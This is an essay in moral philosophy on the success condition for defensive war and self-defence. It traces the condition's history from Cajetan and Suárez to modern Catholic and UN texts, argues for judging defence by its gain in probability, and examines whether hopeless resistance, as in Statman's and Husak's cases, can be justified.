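# Reasonable prospect of success as a condition on risky defensive action

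## The success condition and the rules around it

Just war theory is moral thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers developed it over several centuries, largely by adding conditions, one of which concerns defenders who will probably lose. In an example from Lang's *Against the Odds* (2024), a powerful, expansionist state invades a small, peaceful neighbour that has done nothing to deserve it. The small state's government can order its army to fight, but the army will very probably lose, and a great many people will die in the process.

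The success condition requires that a harmful defensive act have a reasonable prospect of achieving its aim. If the odds are bad enough, a government may not order such an act, however just its cause. "Reasonable" doesn't mean an exact figure; Lang reads it as "not very low".

The success condition belongs to the ethics of war, but the same question arises when one person fights off an attacker. Philosophers have worked out most of the surrounding rules using small-scale cases, which is why their examples often involve grenades and runaway trolleys.

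### Liability and the lesser evil

People have stringent rights against others killing or injuring them. Anyone who uses defensive force must therefore explain how it is consistent with the rights of the person it harms. There are two standard explanations, and two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrate the difference between them.

In the first case, Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone apart from strict pacifists thinks Victim may throw it. The reason is that Attacker, in these circumstances, has no right against this harm, or, as philosophers put it, he is liable to it. The number of lives saved can't explain the permission, since one person dies either way. Because Attacker is liable, he has no complaint about the grenade and no claim to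 compensation if he survives, and he may not throw one back.

In the second case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Engineer can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill Workman, who has threatened nobody and keeps his right not to be killed. If Engineer may turn the trolley anyway, it's because saving five people is a large enough good to override that right. This is a lesser-evil justification, which defends harming people who keep their rights on the ground that the harm prevents a much greater one. Benefits that only slightly outweigh the harm aren't enough, because Workman's right still counts against the act. Many people think the right also gives someone in Workman's position a claim to compensation, and some philosophers think he may even resist by force.

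Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. The usual answer is responsibility for an unjust threat, meaning a threat to someone who isn't liable to it. Suppose a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own, and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. If liability requires blame, she isn't liable. Jeff McMahan argues that she is, because she knew that driving carries risks and chose to drive, so it is fairer for her to bear the bad luck than for the pedestrian to. Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and held that merely causing the threat is enough, even for a person whom the wind has blown down a well onto someone trapped at the bottom. Others think the trapped person may kill in that case even though no one is liable, because each of us may give our own life some extra weight. The driver's case is the more important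 one here, because she imposes a small risk on other people for ordinary, decent reasons.

### Proportionality and necessity

Proportionality limits liability by requiring that harm not be excessive for the good it achieves. If Angela is about to slap Victoria over some spilt tomato juice, and Victoria can defend herself only with a flamethrower, Victoria has to take the slap. Angela is in the wrong, but burning her to death to avoid a slap would be excessive.

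The proportionality requirement takes two forms, because defensive harm can fall on people who are liable to some harm and on people who are liable to none. Suppose Andy attacks Victor, and Victor can save himself with a grenade that will hurt both Andy and a bystander, Billy. Narrow proportionality governs the harm to Andy, which must not exceed the amount he is liable to. Wide proportionality governs the harm to Billy, who isn't liable to any, and requires the good at stake to be big enough to override his right not to be harmed.

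These differ greatly in how much harm they allow. If a gang is trying to kill one innocent person, it seems proportionate to kill many of the gang to protect her. To justify killing someone like Billy, a defender would have to be saving considerably more than one life. McMahan, who drew this distinction, also allows for a mixture, in which an attacker may be liable to part of the harm and a lesser-evil justification may cover the rest. Many philosophers would add that harm one intends is harder to justify than harm one foresees as a side effect.

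Necessity requires that no available option offer a morally better balance between protection and harm. If Victim can stop a murderer by breaking his arm, then killing him is wrong, even though killing a murderer to save a life is proportionate. But necessity doesn't always require the least harmful means. Suppose Victim can escape Villain either by pushing him off a ledge, which will break Villain's leg, or by jumping off himself and breaking his own arm. Victim may push Villain, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. The usual explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less in the comparison.

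Whether a defensive harm is necessary depends partly on how likely each option is to succeed, and no formula settles the judgement. Suppose killing Attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving Victim's life, and breaking Attacker's arm has a 0.1 chance. Most people will say that killing is necessary, even though the much smaller harm might have been enough. If breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance instead, killing would add only 20 percentage points of protection rather than 80, and it's much less clear that this would justify taking Attacker's life.

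It is also unclear which alternatives count when judging whether a defensive act is necessary. Suppose two trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. She can turn the first onto a track where it will kill a workman, or the second onto an empty track. Turning the first is the only way to save the five in its path, so on a strict reading it's necessary. But it looks plainly wrong, because she could save just as many people without killing anybody. If so, a defender has to consider other ways of doing at least as much good, not just other means to the same end.

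### What the defender has reason to believe

A homeowner hears on the news that a dangerous murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who is innocent and knows nothing about the escape, has a car breakdown nearby and rings her doorbell to ask for a phone. She aims her shotgun at the twin. May she shoot?

The man is harmless and has every right not to be shot, so given the facts she may not shoot him, though given her evidence it seems she may. Philosophers therefore distinguish what is permissible relative to the facts from what is permissible relative to the agent's evidence. The same distinction applies to necessity. If Victim could have escaped through a hidden trapdoor, then relative to the facts he had a way out that harmed nobody. But he had no reason to suspect the trapdoor was there, and it seems harsh to count it among his available options.

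Most writing on defensive harm deals with the facts, though a growing part of it addresses evidence and uncertainty. The success condition mainly concerns evidence, because given all the facts, a particular act of defence will usually either work or not. So a *prospect* of success is usually a prospect given what the defender has reason to believe at the time.

### The conditions for going to war

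Just war theorists sort their rules under Latin headings. *Jus ad bellum* covers when resort to war is permissible, and *jus in bello* covers conduct once the fighting has begun. *The Convergence of Traditional Theory and Modern Reality* (2024) quotes a typical modern list of the *jus ad bellum* conditions:

- a just cause, of which resisting an invasion is the clearest example
- a decision by a legitimate authority
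- right intention
- an expected preponderance of good over evil
- a reasonable hope of success
- last resort
- peace as the expected outcome

The same source groups the last four together as "prudential tests". The number of conditions varies by author, but McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* gives the usual number as six. More importantly, each condition is necessary, so a war with an excellent cause is still unjustified if it has no prospect of success.

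"Prudential" is a slightly misleading label because it suggests that a government which ignores the odds is acting foolishly rather than wrongly. Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, grants that the condition requires a strategic estimate of both sides' strength, but she insists that it is a moral condition. A government that fights with no chance of success brings ruin on its own people, which is imprudent, but it also kills people on the other side with no good result to weigh against their deaths.

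Two items on the list also apply to self-defence. The preponderance of good over evil is proportionality, and last resort is roughly necessity. Self-defence has no separate success condition, so a private defender's chances of success matter only through necessity and proportionality, if they matter at all. This difference leads to two disputes. One is over whether a lone victim who cannot win must submit, and the other is over whether the condition is redundant even in war, as Pruss (2022) maintains in *The probability of success condition for a just war*.

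### From moral certainty to reasonable prospects

The advice to consider the chance of winning before going to war is old, but it became a condition of a just war late. In Luke's gospel, a king considers before a war whether his ten thousand men can meet the twenty thousand coming against him. Thomas Aquinas, whose brief thirteenth-century discussion of war was the starting point for later Catholic writers, required only a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention.

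Cajetan, an Italian cardinal and commentator on Aquinas who died in 1534, added the success condition in a very strict form. He argued that a prince should know he has enough power to be morally certain of victory, because otherwise he risks more harm to his state than is fair. Moral certainty falls short of proof, but it is enough for a sensible person to act on without hesitation in serious matters. This account of Cajetan's view comes from the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez, in a passage that the blog post *principle of calculated risk* (2017) reproduces at second hand.

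The Dominican theologian Francisco de Vitoria is also often credited with the condition. Political Theology's *the ethics of a just protracted war* reports the legal scholar Rob McLaughlin's view that Vitoria and Suárez developed it. Vitoria's 1539 lecture on the law of war gives that view only limited support. In the English translation, de Victoria's *The Second Relectio*, none of the sixty points in the opening summary concerns the prince's chance of victory. The lecture does contain a rule about harm. If the King of France has a right to retake Milan, but the war would bring intolerable suffering on both France and Milan, he must give up his right and stay at home. Vitoria applied similar reasoning to single operations. An army may sometimes storm a fortress knowing that innocent people inside will die, but not if taking it would have little effect on the outcome of the war. This is a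 wide proportionality rule. It resembles the success condition because it makes the killing depend on what the killing can achieve, but Vitoria set no minimum chance of winning.

Reichberg's *Suárez on just war* (2011) explains that Suárez often read Aquinas through Cajetan's commentary but sometimes disagreed with it. He rejected Cajetan's requirement that victory be certain. Such certainty is almost impossible to get, he objected, and waiting for it may harm the state. Worse, the rule would prevent a weaker prince from ever making war on a stronger one. For an offensive war, Suárez instead required that victory be at least as likely as defeat. He allowed a defensive war on worse odds, because the defender fights from necessity. A small invaded state could therefore fight even when it would probably lose, which is the case that makes the modern condition look so harsh.

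The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius takes a similar position in *De iure belli ac pacis* (1625/1939). He discusses the prospect of success in a chapter of cautions about going to war, where he also advises that one should often give up a right to avoid fighting. Under the heading on relative strength, he says that anyone who is not much stronger than a wrongdoer should not wage war to punish him. The next headings restrict war to cases of necessity, or to cases that combine the greatest cause with the greatest opportunity. Favourable odds are therefore a condition on the second kind of war, which a ruler could decline.

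Modern Catholic texts differ on whether defence against great odds can be justified. In *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 pastoral letter, the US Catholic bishops listed "probability of success" among the conditions for war. They admitted that it is difficult to apply, and said its purpose is to prevent both irrational resort to force and hopeless resistance where the result would clearly be disproportionate or futile. Since it covers resistance, the condition applies to defenders too, but the bishops added that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be a proportionate form of witness. Paragraph 2309 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church, from the following decade, makes no such allowance. It concerns legitimate defence by military force specifically, and requires four conditions to hold at once, including "serious prospects of success".

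The best-known secular version is in *The Responsibility to Protect*, a 2001 report by an international commission that the Canadian government set up to consider when states may use force to protect people in other countries. The commission required that an intervention have a "reasonable chance of success" in halting or averting the suffering that prompted it, and that its consequences not be likely to be worse than those of doing nothing. The success condition therefore applies to states that can choose not to intervene, not to a country under attack.

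The wording has gone from moral certainty to a probability to a reasonable chance, and none of the modern versions includes a number. International law is more permissive still. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" against an armed attack, with no condition about the odds. As Lang points out, Ukraine had legal permission to resist from the moment Russian troops crossed its border in February 2022, whether or not it was likely to win.

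## What counts as success

A government can't estimate its chance of success until it has decided what it is trying to achieve. The Catechism requires "serious prospects of success" but doesn't define success. Moellendorf, in *Jus ex Bello*, argues that a low likelihood of success can make it wrong to continue a war that was right to begin, but he also leaves open what success is and when to assess it.

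What counts as success can decide whether a war is permissible. Suppose a state with a large army invades a small, mountainous neighbour, whose generals give their cabinet estimates of what fighting back would achieve. They see a 5% chance of freeing the whole country, a 20% chance of keeping the mountain provinces out of enemy hands, a 45% chance of destroying a third of the invader's tanks, and a 70% chance of holding the one good road to the border for ten days while refugees get out. They also see a 65% chance that, after such a war, the invader would leave its other neighbours alone for ten years.

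Most people would say the small state has a reasonable prospect of success if success is defined so that its chance is 70%, but not if it is defined so that its chance is 5%, even though the army, the war and the casualties are the same in both cases.

Defenders are at least as likely to achieve a smaller aim as a larger one that includes it. An army that frees the whole country, for example, has also kept the mountain provinces free. A government that wants to pass the test can therefore keep reducing its aim until its chance of success seems high enough, but each reduction gives up some of the good that was supposed to justify the killing.

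### Victory or something less

Eckert defines success narrowly, as defeating the enemy militarily. She acknowledges that others disagree, including Michael Walzer, who thinks the fighting should stop once a just war's goals are within political reach, even if the enemy has not been overthrown. She replies that war must be a last resort. If a state could achieve its cause without military coercion, it was not justified in going to war, so any success that justifies a war must include some military success.

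That argument shows only that force has to achieve something. Holding a road for ten days is a military success that diplomacy couldn't achieve, but it isn't a triumph over the enemy. If it saves enough people, it's hard to see why it shouldn't count as success.

Besides full victory, Syse (2024), in *What Should We Hope For?*, recognises success in limited war aims, such as slowing an invasion or destroying infrastructure, and psychological success, which means convincing one's own people and allies that one is willing and able to fight. When Germany attacked Norway in April 1940, the Norwegians had very little chance of expelling the Germans. By refusing to give in, they slowed the occupation, increased Germany's losses, and gave important people and resources time to escape. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, also counts a stalemate,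 an armistice, stronger alliances and the survival of most of a state's sovereignty as possible successes.

### McInerney's proposal

McInerney argues that a defender who is certain to lose can still satisfy the condition. His main case is Belgium, which received a German demand for free passage on 2 August 1914. The Belgian army was being reorganised and had no heavy guns, and its chief of staff told the Crown Council that it could not halt the Germans alone. Belgium refused the demand anyway. By McInerney's figures, resistance delayed the Germans by two days, and there were 5,000 civilian casualties in August alone. Most commentators nevertheless think that Belgium was allowed to fight.

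The usual modern view is that only self-defence and the defence of others can be just causes for war. McInerney keeps that view, but argues that a lost war can defend other people by making later aggression less likely. It can do this in three ways:

- The defenders may destroy so much equipment that the aggressor can't attack again.
- They may show that victims will fight even when they can't win, which makes later threats of resistance more credible. The political scientist James Fearon explains Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union in 1939 in this way, as a weak state's attempt to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.
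- They may strengthen the general belief that borders matter, so that fewer governments consider invading and more victims resist.

McInerney thinks all this matters more between states than between individuals, because states have no police force to deter aggressors for them.

I think the basic idea is sound.

People whom an aggressor will attack in ten years have as much claim to protection as people under attack today, but the condition requires a reasonable probability of protecting them. McInerney says it is enough that Belgium's leaders reasonably believed that resistance could protect others. But almost any battle *could* deter somebody. His evidence is that one party leader called giving in a betrayal of Belgium's duty to Europe, and that the official reply to Germany mentioned international obligations. This shows that ministers cared about the rest of Europe, but not that they had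 judged a later invasion less likely if they fought.

Germany's later conduct doesn't support his case either. It continued its offensive, and it invaded Belgium again 26 years later. McInerney answers that Belgium's example may have prevented other wars, and that successful deterrence leaves nothing to observe. That's true, but it means he has no evidence that the deterrence worked. If a resistance collapses quickly, aggressors might even learn that they can invade with few losses. He accepts that some defenders inflict too little damage to deter anyone, and that the argument may not apply to civil wars or humanitarian interventions.

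Liability is a further difficulty. A German soldier marching into Belgium is liable to defensive harm because he threatens Belgians. It's much less clear that he is liable to be killed to deter another government from a different invasion decades later. If he isn't, killing him for that purpose would need a lesser-evil justification, which is harder to establish.

McInerney also considers the objection that his proposal would permit more wars. He replies that proportionality and the other conditions still apply, and that if resistance deters aggression, there will be fewer invasions to resist. The second reply depends on a deterrent effect that he admits nobody can verify.

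### Redefining success afterwards

A defender who can choose among several aims can also wait to see how things go before choosing one. Syse notes that people sometimes redefine success along the way so that they can claim it after an apparent failure, and he mentions Churchill's portrayal of the Dunkirk evacuation. Neilsen wants a broader definition than victory, but she too worries that "success" could become a catch-all applied in hindsight. Braun, in *Just War and Likelihood of Success* (2024), holds that those in authority should define success. That may be unavoidable, but they also have the most to gain from a generous definition. Charles Guthrie, a British field marshal, and Michael Quinlan, a senior civil servant, similarly warn in a passage Braun quotes that fighting on for national or moral values can easily turn into defending a ruler's pride.

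If success is redefined too freely, the condition excludes nothing. An army that aims only to show it is willing to fight achieves that by fighting, so its chance of success is close to 100% however hopeless the battle. McInerney quotes an even stronger claim by the philosopher A. J. Coates, that the more certain a society's defeat is, the more completely a war can vindicate its values. If that counted as success, worse odds of winning would make a war easier to justify. Honour and protest may well be worth something in defeat, but a government can't use them to show that its odds are good.

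To prevent this, an aim should count only if the defender settled on it in advance. A confidential cabinet minute would be enough, since announcing the aim publicly might show the enemy how much pressure to apply. Syse credits Greek resistance in 1940 and 1941 with delaying Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. But it is hard to believe that anyone in Athens was fighting for that delay when Italy invaded in the autumn of 1940, so it can't be what justified the decision to resist, however valuable it was. Governments may change their aims during a war, as Ukraine's did, but they then need a new estimate that covers the harm still to come.

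The aim must also be valuable enough to justify the harm. Destroying a third of the invader's tanks is worth only as much as the attacks it prevents, and a ten-day delay is worth little if nobody uses the time to escape.

Finally, people must be able to see whether the aim has failed. If the border road closes on the fourth day, everyone can see that the delay has failed. No comparable event would show that a government had failed to "send a message" to aggressors. Deterrence can meet this test if the government names the aggressor, the likely victims and a period of time. "Germany will not invade Belgium again within thirty years" would have been an admissible aim in 1914. It had failed by 1940, though that wouldn't prove that the original estimate was unreasonable. "Fewer wars than there would otherwise have been" doesn't meet the test, because nobody could ever tell if it had failed.

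Survival meets all these tests, but the aim must also be something that further fighting can still affect. An essay in Public Discourse (2023) calls "success" a murky concept and says that Ukraine had already achieved it by surviving. In February 2022 survival was a clear and valuable aim, and Ukraine could easily have failed to achieve it. By late 2023, survival could justify further fighting only insofar as stopping would have put it at risk again. The essay also argues that continued operations could lead to a better settlement, which is at least something the fighting might still change.

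### The gain in probability

What the defender needs to know is how much difference the act makes. The gain in probability is the chance that the aim is achieved if one acts, minus the chance that it is achieved if one does not:

Gain = P(aim if one acts) − P(aim if one does not)

Suppose the small state hopes to protect the invader's other neighbours, and they have a 65% chance of ten years of peace if its army fights. If the invader is nearly bankrupt and has little appetite for a second campaign, their chance might be 60% even if the army doesn't fight. Fighting would then raise the chance by only five percentage points, even though 65% looks like a reasonable prospect.

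If the same situation arose a hundred times and each war killed 2,000 people, the wars would kill 200,000 in total. The neighbours would get their ten years of peace in 65 cases, but they would have had it in 60 of them anyway. The wars would therefore add five periods of peace, at 40,000 deaths for each. Dividing the deaths by 65 gives about 3,100, which understates the deaths per added period of peace by a factor of thirteen.

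Adding the generals' estimates for what happens without a war changes the picture for the other aims too:

| Aim | If the army fights | If it does not | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free the whole country | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Keep the mountain provinces free | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Destroy a third of the invader's tanks | 45% | 0% | 45 points |
| Keep the border road open for ten days | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
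| Ten years of peace for other neighbours | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

Fighting adds the same amount to the chance of protecting the neighbours as to the chance of freeing the country, even though protecting the neighbours looked thirteen times as likely to succeed.

A defender has to justify killing people by what the killing achieves, so only the gain from a defensive act can justify its harm. If a shell kills a bystander, the defender can't justify her death to her family by saying that the neighbours will probably have peace, if they would probably have had it anyway. A lesser-evil justification likewise depends on the evil the act prevents, and an act doesn't prevent an evil that wasn't going to happen. Lang comes close to this view when he says that soldiers shouldn't have to sacrifice their lives "for no discernible gain to anyone else".

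The gain and the bare chance are often equal in philosophers' examples, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's grenade case, Victim can save his life only by throwing the grenade. His chance of survival is zero if he doesn't throw it, so the gain from throwing it equals his chance of survival if he does. Governments usually have some chance of success without the risky action, which makes the gain smaller than the bare chance.

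Some writers on war already compare fighting with its alternatives. Guthrie and Quinlan's version of the condition requires a reasonable likelihood that fighting will bring the people a better outcome than "simply doing whatever is possible by other means". In *From Likelihood of Success to Likely Consequences*, McGraw suggests replacing the condition with one about likely consequences. Joustra explains in *Making Sense of “Likelihood of Success” in the Just War Tradition* that these would include the consequences of taking no action. Because McGraw's version covers every consequence, it is hard to distinguish from proportionality. Measuring the gain in probability keeps his comparison but applies it to one stated aim.

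A government that compares war only with surrender will overestimate what war can add, because it can also use what Guthrie and Quinlan call "other means". Hurka points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that the alternatives to war often achieve only some of the same goods, or achieve them to a lesser degree, and may carry risks of their own. Suppose the mountain provinces would have a 20% chance of staying free if the government fought, 12% if it negotiated and 5% if it surrendered. Fighting then adds eight percentage points over negotiation, rather than the fifteen it adds over surrender.

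Fighting can also make survival less likely. In 416 BC Athens told the small island of Melos to join its alliance or face destruction. The Melians refused, and the Athenians destroyed them. Buzar (2024) argues in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?* that the Melians would have lost some independence in foreign affairs by yielding, though he admits that nobody knows exactly what Athenian rule would have been like. If he is right, fighting greatly reduced their chance of survival. Buzar thinks a state whose survival is clearly threatened may fight without calculating its odds. But its government would first have to work out whether fighting makes survival more or less likely, and the Melians seem to have got that wrong.

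## Fighting back without hope of winning

If only the gain from a defensive act can justify its harm, a victim whose resistance gains nothing seems to have no justification for resisting. Suppose a gang of killers has surrounded the shelter where Wayne is hiding, and nobody is coming to help him. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but the rest would almost certainly kill him. May he shoot?

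Most people say yes. But the philosopher Daniel Statman, who published a version of this case in 2008, noticed that some widely accepted premises about self-defence lead to the opposite answer:

1. Killing someone is wrong unless something justifies it, and what justifies killing in self-defence is that it defends the victim.
2. An act that can't avert any of the threatened harm doesn't defend the victim.
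3. Miracles aside, Wayne's shots can't avert any of the harm that threatens him.
4. So self-defence doesn't justify the shots, and Wayne must let the gang kill him without firing.

Statman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that if a moral or legal theory demands this of us, "it seems like a reductio of the theory". In other words, the conclusion is so absurd that one of the premises must be false. It is hard to say which, because the other rules of defence lead to the same conclusion. A shot that can't save Wayne can't be necessary for saving him, and any harm looks excessive if it achieves nothing.

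Real victims can rarely be certain that resistance is useless. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, doubts that anyone would forbid a victim to scratch her attacker if she thought there was even a 1% chance of preventing some future harm. To exclude such hopes, he imagines a man who is slowly killing an innocent woman. She can scratch his arm, but both know this won't stop or delay him, or make him or anyone else less likely to attack people in future. It might even provoke him into hurting her more. Husak still thinks she may scratch him, and he expects nearly everyone to agree, at least at first.

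Denying that a victim may scratch a killer she cannot stop has some strange consequences. If the scratch is wrong, a friend who is also unable to stop the killing is not permitted to help her, and perhaps ought to hold her back. The attacker would also gain protection by being unstoppable, since his victim would be permitted to injure him if he were a little weaker.

One response is that Wayne and the woman act wrongly but nobody should blame them. This conflicts with what most people believe, that the victims in these cases do nothing wrong. Another response is that resistance deters other attackers, but the woman deters nobody. A third is to add an exception for hopeless cases to the rules. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, objects that such an exception would be ad hoc, because it wouldn't explain why the harm isn't gratuitous.

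### Does the victim wrong the attacker?

One question is whether an attacker is still liable to harm when resistance is useless, or whether he keeps his right not to be harmed. Helen Frowe uses a case in which Adversary has been slowly poisoning Victim for weeks. Victim has already swallowed a lethal dose, and there is no antidote.

Jeff McMahan holds that people can be liable only to the least harmful means of averting the threat they pose. Since nothing can avert this threat, Adversary isn't liable to anything. Frowe reaches the same verdict with a weaker requirement. She thinks the harm must be a means of averting the threat, but it need not be the least harmful one.

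In another case, a gunman chases Victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that Victim has a parachute and a gun. Victim could jump to safety, so shooting the gunman is unnecessary. On McMahan's view, this means the gunman isn't liable to be shot, but on Frowe's view he is, because shooting him would avert the threat.

Other philosophers think liability depends only on what the attacker has done, so Adversary is as liable as the gunman. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a middle position. They think attackers lose their usual rights but keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others can easily avoid inflicting.

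If futility removes liability, the gang members keep their right not to be shot. Wayne would then be threatening them unjustly by aiming at them, and they could apparently claim a right to kill him in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem about the gunman on the cliff, but it seems at least as serious here, because the killers would gain their right of defence from their victim's helplessness. McMahan replies in the gunman's case that the original attacker is more responsible for the fact that someone must suffer. The attacker may be more to blame, but Victim chose to shoot when he could have parachuted off the cliff. Wayne has no such escape, so the reply is more convincing in his case.

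Even if Wayne's attackers are liable to be shot, he still needs a reason to shoot them. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) points out that an act can be unjustified even if nobody has a right against it. Suppose a pharmacist has told Pauline, a celebrity, that she may smash his shop window whenever she likes. Smashing it wouldn't violate his rights, but she shouldn't do it if she knows that his insane brother will respond by killing 100 people.

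### Defending one's honour

Statman's own solution is that Wayne still has honour to defend. He thinks a wrongful attacker threatens the victim's life or body, and also threatens her honour by treating victims as "just items to be used, mere objects". A victim who can't prevent the first threat may still be able to resist the second by fighting back. Frowe accepts the basic idea but prefers to talk about defending moral standing, and McMahan prefers dignity.

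Shooting people isn't obviously a way to defend one's honour. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, thinks honour depends on a person's attitude to what he faces, not on whether he gets in a few futile shots. If that's right, Wayne could keep his honour without killing anyone. Husak asks about a victim who scratches her attacker out of hatred and doesn't care about her honour, and it would be odd if that made the scratch wrong.

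Flanigan adds that people can lose their honour. Someone who had none left before the attack would have nothing to defend, and so would not be permitted to resist. Neither would someone whose resistance was so pathetic that it humiliated her further. Frowe and McMahan can avoid this problem, since a murderer can't take away anyone's dignity or moral standing. But then it's unclear what the victim is using force to prevent. We don't normally think people may injure others to affirm something that was never in danger.

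Another problem is that defending honour may not justify much harm. People who suffer grave insults and humiliations aren't allowed to break anyone's arm in return. If threats to honour are that minor, they can't justify killing two gunmen. Statman accepts that they are fairly minor, but says that a victim who can't stop the main attack may respond as forcefully as that attack would warrant. He admits this is an "oddity".

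Frowe instead thinks that a threat to moral standing is more serious when the physical attack is more serious, and that the two add up. Flanigan replies that they must then also add up in ordinary cases, where the victim can stop the attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that killing an attacker is proportionate only if the threat scores at least 100. A beating that would leave the victim using a wheelchair for a long time scores 75, and the contempt behind it is 40% as bad, which adds 30. The total is 105, so the victim could kill to prevent the beating, although neither threat would justify killing by itself. Flanigan thinks this would seriously revise what most of us believe about proportionality. But many people already think one may kill to prevent a crippling beating, so Frowe could reasonably accept the result.

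Frowe has more trouble explaining why a woman who may break her attacker's arm to uphold her moral standing during an assault may not do so when she meets him in the street the next day. Frowe answers that the threat to the woman's standing ends when the physical threat does. Joseph Bowen (2016) and Kimberly Ferzan (2018), whose objections Flanigan reports, are not convinced. An attacker who goes home and boasts about what he did still seems to be treating his victim as someone who doesn't count. Ferzan concludes that the real purpose of hopeless resistance is to express something, and Bowen also sees expressive value in it.

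### Protest, desert and refusing to yield

Flanigan develops that idea into an alternative to Statman's view. He thinks victims who fight back without hope are protesting, meaning that they are expressing their rejection of a wrong. His main example is Frederick Douglass, who was enslaved and fought back against Covey, a "slave breaker". When Covey asked if he meant to persist in his resistance, Douglass said he did, "come what might". Douglass won, and Covey never harmed him again, but he had committed himself to fighting before he could know the outcome. Flanigan thinks Douglass would have been just as justified if he had lost.

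On this view, forceful protest can be a fitting response to an unstoppable wrong, much as gratitude is a fitting response to kindness. To be fitting, the protest must be proportionate to the wrong, directed at those responsible, and adequate. Just as a deep kindness may call for more than a quick "thank you", Flanigan thinks a severe wrong may call for more than the word "no".

One objection is that people can protest without hurting anyone, as Gandhi did on the Salt March. Flanigan replies that non-violence often burdens the victim more than violence does, and that victims don't have to bear extra burdens to spare their attackers. When non-violence is no more burdensome, he says it is a gracious response that the attacker hasn't earned, so violence is the fitting one.

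That reply is not very satisfying, because Flanigan treats fittingness as a basic notion with no deeper explanation. This leaves him with little to say to someone who thinks that shouting is fitting but shooting isn't. It's also unclear that he avoids Bowen's objection about timing. People often protest against wrongs years after they happened, so he needs to explain why violent protest should stop when the attack does.

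Husak's own proposal deals with timing better. He suggests that by scratching her attacker, the woman puts into practice the principle that good should not capitulate to evil. She can refuse to capitulate only while the attack lasts. If her husband tracked down the killer the next day and wounded him, the husband would need a different justification.

Husak thinks that acting on the principle may have impersonal value, meaning value that isn't good *for* anybody, and that this value has to outweigh the attacker's injury. He admits that this value may be "infinitesimal" and that he can't prove it outweighs even a scratch. He also accepts that it would be harder to justify breaking both the attacker's arms and legs, or injuring a large number of attackers. Wayne wants to kill people, so it's doubtful that the principle helps him much. Husak complains that claims about the intrinsic value of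 honour often just restate the judgements they are supposed to support, but one could say the same about his principle.

Another possible reason for fighting back is that the attacker deserves it. WashU's *Will Bell's "Defensive Desert" forthcoming in Philosophy and Public Affairs* outlines William Bell's argument that desert can help to justify defensive efforts that seem futile. Philosophers usually appeal to desert to justify punishment, which raises the timing problem again, since someone who deserves an injury today presumably still deserves it tomorrow. But Bell claims that culpable aggressors deserve *resistance*, which is different from advance punishment and is possible only until the attack ends.

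It's still not clear why an attacker would deserve resistance that doesn't work. A murderer may deserve to have his victim fight him off, but that doesn't explain why he would deserve an injury that leaves him able to kill her.

### Dropping the requirement to succeed

Steinhoff rejects the premise that an act must be able to avert harm to count as self-defence. He thinks the aim of self-defence is to resist an attack, and that people can resist without any hope of stopping it or making it less harmful. A woman who bites and scratches a rapist is defending herself, he says, even if she knows it will make no difference. He therefore denies that justified self-defence has a success condition "worth its name".

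He still thinks that defensive force must be necessary, but he explains this rule in an unusual way. In his view, culpable attackers forfeit their rights even against some unnecessary force, but defenders must still use only necessary force because they owe it to *innocent* people to take fair precautions against harming them. He doesn't think the rule requires literally the least harmful means, or that the means must work.

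Suzanne Uniacke uses "self-defence" more narrowly. In passages that Husak quotes, she says that a person acting in self-defence aims to fend off injury or make it less severe, and can't justify force as self-defence unless he believes it can do this to some extent. Husak doesn't care which definition is right, and he has a point, because telling Wayne that killing two people to no effect counts as self-defence doesn't help much to explain what justifies it.

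Øverland keeps a success condition but applies it loosely to culpable attackers. He thinks they have a weaker claim to protection, so people may sometimes take up arms against them with little or no hope of victory. Statman puts more weight on the victim's interests, such as her interest in keeping her honour. Øverland couldn't find clear examples in which such an interest gives her extra freedom to harm a culpable attacker, though he leaves the possibility open.

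Flanigan objects that inflicting a harm needs a justification even if the person harmed has no right against it. That seems correct, but the justification may not need to be very strong. If their guilt leaves Wayne's attackers with little or no claim against being shot, then refusing to die quietly, whether described as honour, protest or not yielding to evil, might be reason enough to shoot them. The same reason would be far too weak to override an ordinary person's right not to be killed.

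### Attackers who are not to blame

If that is how hopeless resistance is justified, it should be much harder to justify against an innocent attacker. The clearest test is a case where the attacker isn't acting at all, such as when the wind blows a woman down a well towards a man trapped at the bottom. She will survive the fall, but she will crush him to death. His ray gun has too little power left to stop her, but he can blind her before she lands.

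It would be terrible to blind her, and almost none of the arguments for hopeless resistance give him a reason to. She isn't treating him as an object, so she doesn't threaten his honour. He couldn't sensibly protest against anything she is doing, and she doesn't deserve to lose her sight. Her claim to protection is as strong as anyone else's. He also can't appeal to the extra weight he may give his own life, since he will die either way.

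Steinhoff's position is harder to assess. He says that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against *necessary* self-defence. If force that has no chance of reducing the harm can still be necessary for resisting an attack, his view might allow a victim to injure even an innocent attacker with it. He could avoid this by saying that someone who falls down a well isn't an aggressor. But he would still have to explain what a victim with no hope of success may do to an attacker who acts on an innocent mistake.

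The homeowner who mistakes a murderer's harmless twin for the murderer is such an attacker. Suppose the twin can't stop her from shooting him, but could break her jaw by throwing a stone. He has every reason to object. But her mistake is reasonable and she isn't showing contempt for him, so it seems better for him to protest by shouting that she has the wrong man than by breaking her jaw.

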